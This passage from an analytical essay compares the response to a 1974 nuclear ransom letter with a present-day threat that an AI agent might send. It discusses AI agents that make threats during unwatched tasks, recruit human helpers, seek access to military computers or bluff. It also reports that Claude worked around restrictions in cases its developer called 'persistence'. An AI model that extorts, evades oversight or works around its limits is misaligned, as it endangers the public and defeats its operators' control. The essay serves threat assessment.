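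The problem is smaller if helpers have placed a single device, because the police can collect and inspect it, as they could with a human group. It is also smaller if the system hands back control of deployed weapons, because the owner knows how many there are and can examine each one, although the owner would also need to check the command computers for hidden access. A bluffing system has nothing to surrender, so a government that paid might never learn whether the payment had removed a real threat.

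Goldstein's argument is also limited to systems with roughly human-level power that have goals in conflict with humanity's and pursue them rationally. He accepts that much weaker systems would pose little risk and that the model would not fit much stronger ones. The misbehaviour companies have reported so far looks narrower than the pursuit of conflicting goals. According to Anderson, Anthropic described most of its recent cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. If an agent made a threat in order to finish a task, its operator might end the crisis by cancelling the task, without bargaining.

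### The first day in 1974 and now

Suppose a mayor receives a message at 9 a.m. claiming that a nuclear bomb in the city will explode in 24 hours unless someone leaves $200,000 at a particular place. The message could be a letter from a person in 1974 or an email from an AI system today. Either way, a full evacuation would take 14 hours, so the mayor has until 7 p.m. to order one.

In 1974 the police call the FBI, which asks the Atomic Energy Commission for help. There is no standing group to assess the letter and no search team, so scientists in several states spend the morning finding their instruments and arranging flights. Detectives have a postmark, perhaps some fingerprints and a place to watch. By evening the detectives may have left a false ransom, as someone did in Boston, but the scientists are probably still travelling.

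The FBI can now have the laboratories assessing the email within hours, and a local team may already be nearby. Officials ask whether any bomb material is missing and whether the military still controls its weapons. They now also call the AI companies, because whoever sent the email might have used a chatbot to write it. Nobody yet has a particular reason to suspect an AI system acting on its own.

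If a company finds the text of the threat in its records by noon, the records may show that a customer asked for it, in which case the police have someone to arrest. They may instead show that an AI agent wrote it during a task nobody was watching. The company can then preserve the records and look for payments, recruits or attempts to reach military computers. It should probably consult the FBI before stopping the agent, in case helpers have instructions to act if they stop hearing from it.

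If no company finds the text, officials learn much less. The author could be a person who wrote without help, or an AI system running on equipment that no developer monitors. Officials are then in a fairly similar position to 1974, although they know more about the material and have better detectors.

The police would watch the ransom site today, as they did in 1974. In 1974, anyone who came for the money was probably the extortionist or an accomplice. Today the person may believe he is running an errand for an ordinary employer, so officers would have to decide whether to arrest him at once or follow him. If nobody came in 1974, the police could be somewhat reassured, since the extortionist had asked for money and not collected it. An uncollected ransom is less reassuring today, because the AI system may have had no use for the money and may have made the demand only to see how the government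 would respond.

By 7 p.m. the present-day mayor should know whether any material is missing, whether the military still controls its weapons and perhaps who sent the message. If nothing is missing and every weapon is under control, the mayor has a stronger reason to keep people at home than the 1974 mayor is likely to have, and the search can continue overnight.
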